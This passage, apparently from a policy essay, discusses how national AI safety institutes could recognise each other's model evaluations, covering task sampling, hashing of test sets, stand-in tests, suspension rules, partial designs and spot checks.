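A partner can learn a lot from a sample of an institute's tasks if it chooses the sample itself. If 40 of 400 tasks are flawed, a partner that reads 30 chosen at random has only about a 4% chance of seeing none of the flawed ones. By publishing a cryptographic hash of the whole set before testing, an institute can also prove that it didn't change the tasks afterwards. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Anyone who later gets the file can recompute the code and check whether it matches, but nobody can work out the questions from the code.

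For the most dangerous tests, evaluators can compare methods on harmless stand-ins, such as growing a safe microbe using some of the laboratory steps needed for a dangerous one. If two institutes get similar results on the stand-ins, each has some reason to trust the other's secret tests. The inference is imperfect because stand-ins leave out the steps that make a pathogen dangerous.

Software that hides the questions during a test may eventually reduce the need for trust. NIST has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for analysing data without seeing it.

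### Suspension

Governments are more likely to sign an agreement that they can suspend, but partners can't rely on one that can be suspended for any reason. An AI agreement could require written reasons for a suspension, as the US-EU drug agreement does, and limit the suspension to the kind of test in dispute. A dispute over hacking tests would then not stop governments from recognizing each other's language tests.

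Speed is the main difficulty. Drug regulators can take months to settle a dispute because a factory changes slowly, but a new AI model might reach millions of users within days of a suspension. The agreement should therefore specify what happens while a dispute is unresolved, for example by guaranteeing the other institute immediate access to run its own tests. It should also treat withholding a model as a breach. Otherwise a government could keep its promise to accept its partner's results while preventing the partner from producing any.

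### Partial designs

Governments could adopt some of these elements without the rest.

| Design | What a government accepts from abroad | What it still does itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared method | The way of testing | All the tests and all the decisions |
| Shared findings | Scores, transcripts and uncertainty | Decides what they mean |
| Limited scope | Results for less dangerous abilities | Tests for hacking and biological danger |
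| Spot checks | Most results | Repeats a random sample |

Sharing findings without verdicts avoids the dispute over how much risk is acceptable. Suppose both governments in the worked example require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 55%. The institute that recorded 60% would demand them and the one that recorded 52% would not, although the two results are statistically compatible. If each accepted the other's verdicts, the outcome would depend on which institute tested the model. If they exchanged scores and the uncertainty in them, both would see that the model was too close to the limit to call, and could run more tasks.

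Spot checks make recognition worthwhile only if they make the foreign testers more careful or show that they were better than feared. In the earlier model, a country that repeats a fifth of foreign evaluations catches a fifth of the errors but also loses a fifth of the savings. With the distrustful figures it still refuses recognition, since 0.8 × (2 − 2) − 0.5 = −0.5. If the chance of a wrong pass turned out to be 2 in 100, the sum would be 0.8 × (2 − 1) − 0.5 = 0.3, and recognition would be worthwhile.

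Mutual recognition is easiest to start with open-weight models, even between rivals. American and Chinese institutes could each test the same published model with an agreed public method, exchange their findings and repeat any result they doubted, all without needing permission. But the leading American models are closed, so American institutes would mostly be testing Chinese models while Chinese institutes couldn't test the leading American ones. China would probably want at least one strong American model included.
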